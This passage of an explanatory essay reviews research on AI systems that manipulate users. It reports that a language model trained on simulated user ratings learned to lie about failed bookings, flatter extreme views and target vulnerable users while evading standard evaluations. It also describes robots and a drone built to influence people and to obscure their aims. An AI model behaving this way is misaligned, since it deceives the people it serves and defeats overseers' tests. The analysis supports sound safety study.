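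*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' ratings produces manipulation. The researchers repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts and covered therapy, booking travel, advice about risky actions and political questions.

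The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users' harmful wishes, agree with extreme political views and tell people that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters showed similar effects.

In the therapy conversations, they also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% would, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, so a developer relying on average scores would have missed the problem.

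Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task the trained model went from lying about bookings to talking people out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

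This evidence is about language models trained on ratings. No real people took part, the conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and Williams and colleagues call their simulation of risky advice unrealistic. The model mostly learned to win approval, and the study did not measure lasting changes in what anyone wanted. The robots in the human trials of adaptation did not train on ratings, so the results don't show that those robots would manipulate people. But they do give developers a reason not to train a household robot to maximize customers' ratings.

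### Robots built to influence people

Some roboticists deliberately design robots to influence their partners. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), a robot builds towers with a partner and scores best if both reach for the closest block, so it learns to guide the partner towards that block. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) extends this kind of learning to partners whose reactions change over time.

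In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested how long such influence lasts. In simulated traffic, 45 people online and 10 at a steering wheel met a self-driving car 36 times. The car received a higher reward when they slowed down, and it treated every meeting as a new game in which the driver would respond the same way. Drivers gave way at first, but by the end the online participants passed the car significantly more often and those at the steering wheel got significantly further along the road (both p < 0.001).

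Sagheb and colleagues then sustained the robot's influence by making its aims harder to infer. Eleven people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone whose objective was to go first. One version always gave way at the same distance, while the other switched at random between pushy and cautious flying because its reward included a bonus for keeping people unsure of its aims. Over 25 crossings, the second version spent significantly less time backing away from people.

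The drone's method is the opposite of showing people what the robot has inferred, and in a home it would make the robot harder to correct. But these experiments measured what people did, and none of the three papers shows that a robot changed what people value. Someone who waits for a drone has not come to enjoy waiting, and someone who follows a robot's better way of carrying a table has not necessarily changed their priorities. The fading influence is mildly reassuring for the driving case, where people could see what the car was doing and had a reason to resist. An owner who comes to like what the robot tends to serve would have no reason to resist.

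### Can a designer limit how far preferences move?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on how much. At each moment, they compare the person's expected preferences with those the person would have had under a baseline, such as a world without the system:

shift at time t = distance(average preferences with the robot, average preferences under the baseline)

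The sum of these shifts over time must stay within a fixed limit, and each shift must stay below a separate limit. If the limit on each shift is 0.1, the warning about spills exceeds it because it moves w by 0.6.

Kanwal and Tran present the second limit as a cap on the speed of change, but it caps the distance from the baseline, so even a slow change over several years would break it. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step, so a permanent shift of 0.05 in an owner's w uses up 0.05 of the budget each day, or 1.5 in a month. Because the formula compares averages, the measured shift is zero when a robot is equally likely to raise or lower an owner's w by 0.3. The chess program exploited the same gap when it swapped its rewards without changing the odds.

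The shift is harder to measure than to define because nobody can observe w directly. Suppose an owner chose the long route on 50% of trips before the robot arrived and on 70% afterwards. As before, the estimated w depends on the β the engineer assumes.

| Assumed β | w before | w after | Shift | Within a limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.90 | 0.53 | No |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.43 | 0.05 | Yes |
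| 10 | 0.375 | 0.38 | 0.005 | Yes |

The same behaviour can therefore pass or fail depending on β. Kanwal and Tran suggest avoiding this by comparing how people would act in a fixed situation. The shift is then 20 percentage points, whatever β is. But a shift of that size could mean either that the owner has come to care more about spills or that they have learned that the short corridor has a loose tile.

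The baseline also can't be observed, because no owner lives both with and without the robot. A company could give robots to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves after a few months. That would show the average effect, but it could miss an effect limited to a few susceptible people, such as the 2% the language model affected. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the distance, the baseline or the limits, and they report no experiment. They also argue that the requirements should increase with a system's influence, which would spare a robot arm that discards its user's goal after each reach.

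Gârbacea (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers of language models can manage the risk of manipulation by personalising within safety constraints that apply to everyone. The booking assistant example suggests that such constraints need care, since filtering out the assistant's lies still left it with a subtler way to steer people.

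Kanwal and Tran also propose that a system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This is easier to check, because an engineer can compare the drink robot's warning with its record of spills without knowing anything about w, and forbid the warning if it exaggerates. The check would catch the robot in the two-step example, but it would miss a system that steers its owner by choosing which true things to say, as the booking assistant could do by mentioning real bad weather.
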